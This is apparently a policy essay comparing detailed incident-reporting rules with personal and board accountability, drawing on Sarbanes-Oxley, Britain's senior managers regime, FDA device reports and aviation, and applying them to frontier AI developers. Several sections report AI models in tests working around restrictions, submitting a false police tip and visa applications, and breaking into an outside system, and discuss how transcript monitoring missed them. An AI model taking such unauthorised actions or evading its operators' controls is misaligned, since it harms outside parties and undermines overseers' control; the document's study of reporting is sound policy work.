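Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried for false certification. The hospital company had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five people who had served as its finance chief pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud. He said they had hidden it from him. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

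The signature proved that Scrushy had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false, which was the problem the signature was meant to solve. Four years later, a judge in a shareholder suit found him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Civil courts require less proof than criminal ones, which is one reason heavier criminal sentences do not always add much deterrence. Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs and a lower-ranking signatory, fared worse than Scrushy in the criminal courts. He admitted charges that included false certification and received 27 months in prison.

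Prosecutors have seldom used section 906 since. The number of convictions under it understates how many executives went to prison over false accounts, because prosecutors can charge the underlying fraud without relying on the certificate. But their limited use of the section suggests that the certificate has added little to what they could already do.

Certification also works better for financial accounts than for incident reports. Companies must file accounts every quarter, so an executive who wants to hide a loss has to sign a false certificate, but an executive who hides an incident may never have to sign anything.

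### Named managers in British finance

The British regime grew out of a parliamentary commission's finding, after the 2008 financial crisis, that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming not to know what was happening or by pointing to collective decisions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* quotes the commission's term for the second tactic, an "accountability firewall".

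The Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and was extended to insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The regime has three layers.

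- **Senior managers** hold the most important posts, including chief executive, finance chief, and the chairs of the board and its risk and audit committees. Each has a statement of responsibilities, and a map shows how the responsibilities fit together.
- **Certified staff** can do serious harm without being senior managers. Their employer must confirm every year that they are fit for the job.
- **Conduct rules** apply to nearly everyone. Senior managers must also tell regulators anything that the regulators would reasonably expect to know.

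The map establishes in advance who is accountable for what, so when something goes wrong, the regulator does not have to search a committee's minutes for the person who made the decision.

Under the duty of responsibility, a senior manager is liable for a rule breach in their area only if the regulator proves that they failed to take the steps a reasonable person in that post would have taken, as Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove their innocence, but dropped the idea before the regime began. Even so, a British regulator has an easier task than a Delaware shareholder, who must show that a director knowingly neglected their duty.

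### What the regulator's own evaluation found

The best source on the regime's effects is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), which drew on regulatory data, interviews, and surveys of firms and the authority's own supervisors. Of the senior managers who responded, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the firms. About 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold people to account.

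These figures are self-reported, and respondents had reason to answer favourably, because a bank that tells its regulator that an accountability law has changed nothing invites scrutiny. The PRA acknowledged that it is difficult to interpret a survey in which it questioned firms it regulates. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 firms concerned. But a larger sample would not have helped much if every firm had the same reason to answer favourably.

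Bank employees gave a more independent view. In a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, the share who believed their leaders took responsibility when things went wrong rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The survey can't establish whether the regime caused this change in perceived behaviour, because it had no comparison group outside the regime and the set of banks it covered grew over those years.

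The administrative data are less flattering:

| What the evaluation measured | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary cases against senior managers that firms reported to the PRA, over about four and a half years | 16, against roughly 7,850 senior posts | Managers behaved very well, or firms rarely disciplined them or reported it |
| Serious risk events that led firms to cut someone's variable pay, 2014 to 2018 | Nearly 400 | Firms do cut pay, but the data did not show that the regime added to this |
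| Applications for senior posts in the year to September 2020 | 1,360, of which firms withdrew 98 | The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, though some withdrawals may have been rejections in practice |

The PRA described the number of disciplinary cases that firms reported as modest and planned to remind firms of their duty to report. A regime built to make individuals accountable thus had trouble getting firms to report on them, which is relevant to anyone designing an incident-reporting law.

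Some changes went beyond paperwork. Supervisors began asking firms to name the senior manager who would fix each important problem, and firms described better handovers and clearer board responsibilities. These changes could plausibly prevent harm, because a problem is less likely to be neglected when someone is responsible for fixing it. The evaluation did not measure whether banks had fewer failures as a result.

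### How often regulators punish someone

By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers, under a regime that covered almost 50,000 firms. The FCA later reported that among the investigations of this kind it closed between January 2022 and 2024, two led to a fine or public censure and 28 led to no formal action.

GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* describes the only penalty in the regime's early years. In 2018, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns. They therefore first used the new rules against an executive whose actions could have discouraged people from reporting problems.

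The next case concerned oversight at TSB, a bank that locked many customers out of their accounts when it moved to a new computer system in 2018. The PRA later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*. TSB paid £48.5 million, nearly 600 times as much. The PRA then fined the former head of Wyelands Bank £118,808 for failing to control the business properly. JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* counts this as only the third successful case since 2016 against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules.

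Penalties have become more common since then, but they are slow. In 2026 the FCA fined and banned a former chief executive of SVS Securities, an investment firm, for conduct in 2018 and 2019, under principles that applied before the regime covered his firm (FCA, 2026). A similar delay at an AI developer would be longer than the time since ChatGPT was released in 2022.

The small number of cases could mean that the threat deters misconduct. Latham & Watkins report that regulators see the regime as more successful as a deterrent than as a source of fines. Rundle (2021), in *The SMCR, five years on*, doubted that the regime had clearly improved company cultures but found that having a defined area to answer for sobered many managers. Fear of investigation can be stronger than the statistics justify, since an investigation may stall a career for years even if it ends in no action. But regulators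 have an interest in claiming that the regime deters misconduct, and the small number of cases could equally mean that managers have learned they are unlikely to be punished.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The British government began cutting the regime back in July 2025, aiming to halve its administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that firms wanted to end annual certification. Several described the certificate as a formality that gave them no information beyond their own records. A first set of changes took effect in April 2026, and the two regulators proposed a second set on 22 October. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) says the second set should save firms about £2 billion over ten years.

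The proposals would abolish the certification layer. Firms would still write statements of responsibilities but would not routinely send them to the regulators. They could appoint some senior managers, including the chairs of the risk and audit committees, by notifying the regulator after doing their own checks. Chief executives, chief risk officers and board chairs would still need advance approval. The changes depend on a bill that was still in the House of Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). They would take effect in the second half of 2027.

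The duty of responsibility would still apply to managers, whether regulators approve them or firms only notify regulators of their appointment. Britain is cutting detailed rules from its accountability regime while keeping the threat of personal penalties. This supports the view that much of the paperwork was unnecessary, but the evidence comes mainly from 58 consultation responses, many from the firms that bear the cost. Some lawyers disagree. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports warnings that unsuitable people could be appointed if companies do the vetting.

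### Would accountable people rather not know?

The main objection to personal liability is that punishing people for what they know gives them a reason to avoid learning about problems. A chief executive might tell staff to discuss odd model behaviour by phone rather than in writing, or set the threshold for briefing the board so high that nothing reaches it. Staff may also hold back information without being told to if they see that their boss dislikes bad news.

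*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from nuclear power. Juraku and Sugawara found that Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance procedures continued. This shows that organisations can avoid learning about a catastrophic risk, but not that personal liability caused them to.

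The usual reply is that a well-written duty also covers failing to ask. How far this is true depends on the legal test:

| Device | An executive who didn't know, but should have asked | An executive who deliberately avoided finding out |
|---|---|---|
| **Delaware oversight duty** | Usually safe if some reporting system existed | Liable if shareholders can prove bad faith |
| **Section 906 certificate** | Not guilty, because the offence requires knowledge | Prosecutors can argue that deliberate blindness counts as knowledge, but a jury must be convinced |
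| **British duty of responsibility** | Liable if a reasonable manager in that post would have asked | Liable, and possibly banned for lack of integrity |

The Delaware test is the most open to this objection. A board must have some reporting system, but each warning the system produces could become evidence that the directors consciously ignored a problem. Directors who care only about avoiding liability are therefore safest with a respectable system that rarely gives them bad news.

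British regulators have punished managers for failing to ask questions. Abarca was at fault for relying on a supplier's assurance that its systems were ready without checking it properly. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* describes the need to verify what others confirm as a main theme of his case. In September 2026 the FCA banned two former managers of Vector Wealth, a firm that had sold risky bonds on behalf of a disqualified director. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026) draws the lesson that managers cannot escape responsibility by showing that they did not understand their own statement of responsibilities.

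In the United States, if misconduct forces a listed company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and finance chief repay their bonuses from the period. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. Executives therefore can't avoid repayment by remaining ignorant of misconduct, but the rule may also make them reluctant to correct the accounts.

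"Reasonable steps" will be harder to judge in AI than in banking. The Mills Review, an FCA review of AI in retail finance, found in July 2026 that the regime comes under strain as AI systems act more independently, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). A manager may clearly be responsible for a system but have trouble showing that anyone had meaningful control over it. Bank regulators can also compare a manager with hundreds of others who have done the same job, whereas very few people have been responsible for containing a frontier model.

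### When the executive already knows

A duty to ask does nothing about an executive who has asked, received a bad answer and decided to bury it. Personal liability can make this temptation stronger. The earlier deterrence test counted only what a company gains from silence, but an executive may also face a personal penalty if they report honestly. Let r be the chance that an honest report leads to a penalty for the underlying incident, and S the size of that penalty. The executive gains by hiding the incident when

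> G + r × S > d × q × F

where G is any other gain from silence and F is everything the executive loses if the authority detects and proves the concealment.

Suppose an executive faces a £500,000 penalty for letting a model escape, and honestly reporting the escape carries a one in five chance of that penalty. The expected cost of reporting is then £100,000. If the authority has a one in ten chance of detecting and proving concealment, the penalty for concealment must exceed £1 million to deter it, even if the executive has nothing else to gain by it. Doubling the penalty for the escape would double the penalty needed to deter concealment. A law that punishes individuals for incidents therefore has to punish concealment much more heavily, or it may produce fewer reports.

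British practice has moved in that direction. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban and a fine against Staley because he had recklessly approved a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*. His fine was about £1.1 million, while Abarca, who had supervised badly but had not misled the regulator, was fined less than a tenth of that and was not banned.

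## Which approach produces more useful reports?

Detailed rules produce reports that are easier to compare and that arrive sooner once a company knows about an incident. They are less effective at getting companies to explain incidents candidly, and the threat of lawsuits against directors may make explanations worse. No study has compared the two approaches on the same incidents. The evidence comes from medical devices, hospitals, cybersecurity and aviation, and none of it applies exactly to frontier AI developers.

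A useful report passes five tests:

- **Timely:** it arrives while the recipient can still limit the harm or warn others.
- **Complete:** the incidents that matter get reported, and each report contains the facts a reader needs.
- **Comparable:** it uses the same definitions and fields as other companies' reports, so readers can spot patterns.
- **Candid:** it explains what went wrong, including the company's own mistakes.
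- **Leads to action:** somebody changes something because of it.

The tests can conflict, because a company that must report within three days will rarely know the cause by then. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compare reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. For severe AI incidents, they suggest that the company send a quick first notice and add details as it investigates.

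### Occurrence, detection and notification

Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures show that a reporting deadline may control only a small part of the delay between an incident and its disclosure. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The site's filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. The October date comes from the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

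| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the false tip to Anthropic's discovery of it | 18 July to 28 September | 72 days |
| From discovery to telling the police | 28 September to 7 October | 9 days |

The police called the delay unacceptable. Hoefer points out that the episode involves at least three delays, and that a legal deadline usually limits only the one that starts at detection. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by six days, from day 81 to day 75. The first 72 days passed before detection, and that period depended on how soon Anthropic checked what its model had done.

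Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing transcripts, the step-by-step records of a model's work. Its review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to the company's statement in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that even a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts left out a batch that recorded a January break-in at another organisation. Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering material for METR's outside investigation.

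Board accountability could shorten this longer delay before detection. A director who answers for safety has a reason to ask how often anyone reads the transcripts. A reporting deadline that starts at detection doesn't encourage anyone to check, and it may even reward a company for checking less often. But no study has measured whether companies with accountable boards detect incidents sooner.

### Late reports on medical devices

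Once a company knows about an incident, a fixed deadline helps, though less than its wording suggests. American law requires medical device manufacturers to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022 to see how often manufacturers met the deadline. The results below are from BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

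| Time between the manufacturer learning of the event and the FDA receiving the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The widely quoted figure of over 1.2 million late reports includes undated reports as well as the 600,497 that were certainly late. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late, and two-thirds of those took more than six months. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Manufacturers were late more often with high-risk devices, where speed mattered most, than with low-risk ones (22.4% of dated reports against 6.9%).

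These are poor results for a rule that has been in force for decades, but Everhart and colleagues could count the late reports only because the law sets a 30-day deadline. If the law had required only "prompt" reports, each manufacturer could have defended its own delay, and nobody could have calculated the percentage that were late. The manufacturers supply the dates, however, so a company could make a late report look on time by misstating when it learned of the event.

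### When the company decides what is material

American securities law offers a test of the alternative, in which a company judges whether an incident is important enough to disclose. Under an SEC rule that took effect in December 2023, a listed company had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company had to make that decision "without unreasonable delay", which is a standard rather than a fixed deadline.

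The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed filings from about the first year of the rule. Companies made 78% of the disclosures within eight days of discovering the incident. That looks much better than the device makers' record, but the figure covers only incidents that companies chose to disclose. If a company wrongly decided that a breach was immaterial and did not report it, the breach would not appear in the data.

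The filings also contained little information. Fewer than 10% described the incident's material impact, even though companies were filing because the incident mattered to investors. This may partly reflect the short deadline, since a company often can't estimate its losses within days. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes a similar problem with listed companies' disclosures to investors about AI risks, which tend to be high-level and lack technical detail. The paper therefore favors reports triggered by a specific event, because they leave a company less discretion than a periodic account of its own risks.

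Detailed rules do more than board accountability to shorten the time between detecting an incident and reporting it, mainly because outsiders can see when a company misses the deadline. The SEC rule is only partial evidence about board accountability, because executives and directors could face consequences for misleading investors, but no named person was responsible for reporting every serious incident.

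### How much gets reported at all

The clearest evidence on missing reports comes from hospitals, because reviewers there had an independent count of the harm. They had identified harmful events from the medical records of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, and then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained those events. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in 2012 by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, estimated that the systems had captured 14% of them.

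Staff had not recognised 61% of all the events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. The inspector general recommended giving hospitals a list of potentially reportable events, which is an argument for more detailed rules. A follow-up report in 2025 found that hospitals still failed to capture half of the harm.

These were internal systems, so the information was lost before any duty to tell the government could apply. The same happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. A director could be held accountable for whether staff report, but would need something like the inspector general's independent count to know that reports were missing.

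Surveys of health workers suggest the same. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled survey results on medical devices and found that about 45% of workers had encountered harm or a malfunction, while about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from slightly different sets of surveys with widely varying results, so the gap between them is approximate.

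Vague duties also let companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim write that American regulators had not made clear which documents about safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers responded by denying that defects existed, giving confusing answers, or saying the problems were unrelated to safety. One later voluntarily recalled vehicles for the same problems it had said were not safety defects.

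Reports from several sources can fill some of the gaps. Wei and Heim cite research estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the authorities. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Having several sources may work less well for AI. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records from July, but only Anthropic could tell them that an AI model had written it.

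Near misses are the other large omission. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. A rule that requires reports only after serious harm would therefore exclude most of the evidence that could help prevent such harm.

### What an individual report leaves out

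Anthropic's account was informative about how its models behaved but left out basic facts about scale. 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn, gửi biểu mẫu*, relaying reporting by the Washington Post, says the company did not disclose how many incidents it had found. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that it also withheld the names of the outside organisations, at the request of some of them. Such a request is a reasonable ground for omitting a name from a public document, but not from a confidential report to a regulator.

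Even the dates of the visa applications are unclear. PJ Media dates 19 of the 20 to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) dates all 20 to 2026. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, so the department learned of most of the applications either within ten weeks or after more than a year, depending on which account is right. A reporting form with a required date field would normally make the dates clear.

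Members of Congress had already run into this problem over the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked again whether anyone had noticed anomalous activity in the test environments before 23 July, a question Anthropic had not addressed in its first reply. The office also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. The answers would show whether Anthropic had missed a warning, which a company might prefer to omit from an account it writes in its own format.

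Detailed rules are better for completeness because they specify what staff should report and make omissions visible. But they don't guarantee that staff fill in the form properly. Nearly one in six of the device reports lacked a valid date, even though the FDA asks for one.

### Comparing one developer with another

The clearest advantage of detailed rules is that they make reports comparable. The device study covered 3,028 manufacturers, and because all of them reported to the same database, its researchers could trace more than half of the late reports to three manufacturers and 13 devices. The FDA could start with those three companies, which would have been very hard to identify if each manufacturer had described its incidents in its own way.

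Nobody could do the same for AI developers in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information on any. The material the companies did publish was not comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI described how people had misused their models, while Meta published quarterly reports about its social platforms but nothing similar about frontier AI. A reader could not have worked out which company had the most incidents, or whether the companies meant the same thing by "incident".

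Judgements of materiality cause a related problem. Some companies announced breaches that they had not judged material in the section of the SEC's form meant for material cyber incidents. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to use a different section for such breaches, because investors might otherwise be unable to tell which breaches companies had judged material.

A common definition for AI incidents now exists, though companies don't have to use it. In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into the behaviour. By Hoefer's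 reading, the visa forms look much like a control incident and fit poorly into the older category of a cyber attack.

The word "significant" still leaves room for disagreement. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with narrow criteria and widening them later, as the FDA did with another monitoring system. They also describe how the FDA sorts events by severity, whether anyone had seen them before, and whether the product caused them. AI regulators could ask the same three questions about an escaped model.

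### Candour and the aviation model

A form can require a root-cause analysis, but it can't make the writer honest. Aviation's answer is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected voluntary reports since the 1970s. It depends on a division between two agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots and can punish them, while the space agency NASA runs the reporting system and has no power over them. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and crosses an active runway, but no accident follows:

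1. The pilot sends NASA a report with a name and contact details, so that analysts can ask questions.
2. NASA removes the identifying details and returns the part that names the pilot, which serves as proof of filing.
3. Analysts look for hazards, alert people who can fix them, and add the anonymous report to a public database.
4. If the FAA learns about the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation. It will normally waive the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within 10 days, broke the rule inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years.

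The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and separate rules require operators to report accidents. ASRS therefore supplements mandatory reporting. The conditions for avoiding a penalty are quite detailed, but they reward the person who reports.

According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had shown. They attribute its success to confidentiality, protection from enforcement, and involving the industry early in the design. They add that a separate agency has another advantage, because a regulator may not welcome reports that reflect badly on its own work.

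Copying the design does not guarantee the same result. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

AI developers may resemble the railways more than the airlines. They compete intensely, and their employees have almost no unions that could help run a joint programme, as aviation unions help run some of the FAA's other schemes. Anonymity would also be harder to protect. A report about crossing the wrong runway could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but a detailed report of a new kind of model escape might point to one company and a team of ten people. Any protection lawmakers offer would have to work even if readers guess who wrote the report.

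### What shareholder suits do to disclosure

Board accountability would change the incentives of the people who approve a report. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) studies a related question using derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, as in the Delaware oversight cases. Twenty-three American states made these suits harder between 1989 and 2005 by requiring shareholders to ask the board to sue first, and boards rarely agree to sue their own members.

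The states changed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare companies covered by the new laws with companies not yet covered. Companies disclosed more once the new laws covered them, issuing more earnings forecasts and voluntary filings and writing longer discussions of their results. The effect came mainly from companies that had faced a higher risk of derivative suits and from those with more uncertain businesses.

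This suggests that an AI developer's directors, if they fear shareholder suits, might file the required form but leave out the optional explanation, which a shareholder could use against them. Stronger board liability could then make reports less candid, even if it also made directors take safety more seriously.

The study alone does not establish which approach produces more useful reports. It measured how much companies disclosed, and a longer report can be less honest than a short one. The disclosures were mostly about financial performance and did not involve hidden accidents. Companies may also have disclosed more for a different reason, to reassure investors who had lost the protection of lawsuits, since the effect was stronger where lawsuits had been an important way to discipline managers.

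In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019), Houston, Lin and colleagues found the opposite pattern for a different kind of suit, class actions by investors. They studied court rulings that changed the risk of these suits. When the risk fell, companies issued fewer earnings forecasts, and the drop was mainly in forecasts of bad news.

The two results may be compatible. Investors who bring class actions claim that the company misled them, so early disclosure is a defence. Derivative suits usually accuse directors of running the company badly, so disclosure can supply evidence against them. If so, holding directors liable for concealing an incident should encourage disclosure, while holding them liable for the incident itself should discourage it. This is an inference from financial disclosure, but it fits the earlier calculation for an executive who already knows about an incident.

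Wei and Heim find that few systems succeed at both helping an industry learn and punishing those responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Hoefer makes the same point about AI, arguing that a report of what failed and what engineers knew is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is for preventing the next incident.

Anthropic's disclosures show that candour can hurt a developer even without a lawsuit. The company said that most of the behaviour was "persistence", in which a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete its task. On the day it published this, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", NDTV Profit reports. Lawyers at other developers could reasonably conclude that a shorter report is safer. But Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale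 Collective, an AI safety group, thought that Anthropic had said too little and should investigate the causes further, according to 24h.

Neither approach is good at producing candid reports. A detailed rule can at least require an explanation by a set date, and a director who signs the explanation has a reason to check it. But if directors can also be punished for what the explanation reveals, they have a stronger reason to keep it short.

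### From report to remedy

A report achieves little if nobody has the time or authority to use it. The device manufacturers sent the FDA an average of about 110,000 reports a month. The database often informs the agency's safety decisions, but no staff could investigate each one. AI regulators would receive far fewer reports but would also have far fewer people. Gailmard and colleagues note that the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

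Gailmard and colleagues would therefore require developers to report only narrowly defined, severe events at first, and let anyone report other problems voluntarily. This would keep the number of mandatory reports manageable, but reporting most near misses would be voluntary. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems suffer from missing and incomplete reports even when they protect the people who report.

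Within a company, board accountability makes reports more useful than detailed rules do, because a report alone doesn't make anyone responsible for fixing the problem. The inspector general found in 2012 that hospitals changed few policies or practices in response to incidents their staff reported. The British practice of asking which senior manager will fix a problem addresses a cause of inaction that a better reporting form would not.

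Anthropic acted without a legal order. It ended the automated test that had produced the false tip, and cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Before the wider review, it had disabled access only for some high-risk tests. According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, the Super Intelligence Force told all developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but set out no penalties for failing to do so.

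The best evidence that mandatory reports can reduce harm comes from data breach laws. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report breaches to the attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care once they knew they would have to report. The wording of the laws also mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies in those states did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

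## What does each approach cost?

Detailed rules cost more to write than broad duties but less each time somebody applies them, so they tend to be cheaper for events that happen often and more expensive for rare ones. Most measured costs come from finance, where companies have spent far more on checking their reports than on getting an executive to sign them.

### When a rule pays for itself

In Kaplow's analysis, the cheaper choice therefore depends on how many cases the law will have to deal with. A "case" here need not be a lawsuit. An engineer who asks a lawyer whether last night's odd model behaviour was "serious" has created one, and the company pays for the advice even if no official ever hears about it. The two approaches cost the same when the number of cases reaches

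> N = (cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the standard) ÷ (cost per case under the standard − cost per case under the rule)

Beyond that number, the rule is cheaper. The figures below are illustrative. A minor incident might be a model reaching a blocked website during a test without doing any damage.

| | Common minor incidents | Rare severe incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing the rule | $2 million | $5 million |
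| Cost of writing the standard | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost per case under the standard | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Cost per case under the rule | $2,000 | $600,000 |
| **Break-even number of cases** | **100** | **12** |
| Assumed frequency | 500 a year | One every two years |
| Time to break even | About 10 weeks | 24 years |

The rule for severe incidents costs more to write because its drafters have to imagine events that nobody has seen. It also cuts the cost of each case by a smaller share, since a serious escape needs an expert investigation however the law is worded.

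A rule breaks even only if it applies to enough cases before lawmakers need to rewrite it. Over three years, the rule for minor incidents would apply to 1,500 cases, far more than the 100 it needs to break even. The rule for severe incidents would apply to one or two, far fewer than the 12 it needs. The assumed number of minor incidents is a guess, but if the attorney general's figure is right, OpenAI alone told California's investigators of more than 80 incidents.

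The formula covers only the cost of making and using the law. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. Suppose a vague duty leads a company to withhold a warning that could have prevented $50 million of damage. That loss is about ten times what the legislature saved by not writing the rule for severe incidents. But a detailed list that omitted the event could cause the same loss.

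### What American companies paid to check their accounts

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess each year whether their company's controls over financial reporting work. At larger listed companies, an outside auditor must also check this assessment. These checks give the chief executive a basis for signing the accounts, so their cost is a rough guide to what an AI developer would spend before an executive could responsibly sign an incident report. Section 404 combines the two approaches, since managers have a broad responsibility and auditors follow detailed standards.

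The SEC's forecast was much too low. The agency expected the rule to cost $91,000 per company and $1.24 billion a year in total, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The SEC's acting chief accountant at the time later admitted in Compliance Week that the agency had not understood how much work the checks would take. One critic said the forecast was wrong by a factor of 48. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) calls that criticism unfair because the SEC had said its figure excluded auditors' fees. The paper cites an estimate that Fortune 1000 companies spent an average of $5.9 million each in the first year.

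An SEC survey of finance executives (2009) found that after regulators simplified the requirements in 2007, the average annual cost at companies subject to both parts of section 404 fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, and the median fell from $1.19 million to $1.04 million. The largest component was the company's own staff time, which executives had to estimate, and those who disliked the law had a reason to estimate high.

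Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, avoided this problem by comparing companies just above and below $75 million of publicly held shares, the threshold below which the law let companies delay compliance. Coates and Srinivasan report that compliance raised audit fees by 86%. For an average company worth $135 million, that was about $528,000, or 0.4% of its value, in a single year. Iliev found that section 404 made reported earnings more cautious, as Congress intended, but lowered the market value of small firms overall.

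Researchers disagree about whether these costs lasted. Coates and Srinivasan conclude from surveys that costs fell steadily as companies and auditors gained experience. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues report no lasting fall among small companies between 2004 and 2015. Companies that had to get an auditor's check spent 25% more on overheads and 50% more on audit fees than exempt companies. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then widened again after regulators began examining auditors' work on controls more closely. McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the auditor's check made the accounts more reliable.

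More recent figures are lower. In GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a sample of companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023 paid a median of $219,000 (13%) more in audit fees in the year they lost it. But one company director told GAO that the company's auditors spent 8,000 hours testing controls in 2024, up from 3,000 in 2012, and that fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The auditing standard had not changed since 2007, and the director blamed growing demands from the audit regulator, which said its approach had been consistent. If the director is right, the cost of a duty depends heavily on how much evidence inspectors expect, which lawmakers can't tell from the duty's wording.

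### Estimates for the British regime and the AI laws

The latest proposals for changing Britain's Senior Managers Regime should save firms £2 billion over ten years, which is the best available guide to what the regime costs. That is £200 million a year, or about £4,000 for each of the nearly 50,000 firms covered, though a large bank will save far more than a two-person advice firm. The government wants its reforms as a whole to halve the burden. If they cut it by no more than half, firms must have been spending at least £400 million a year.

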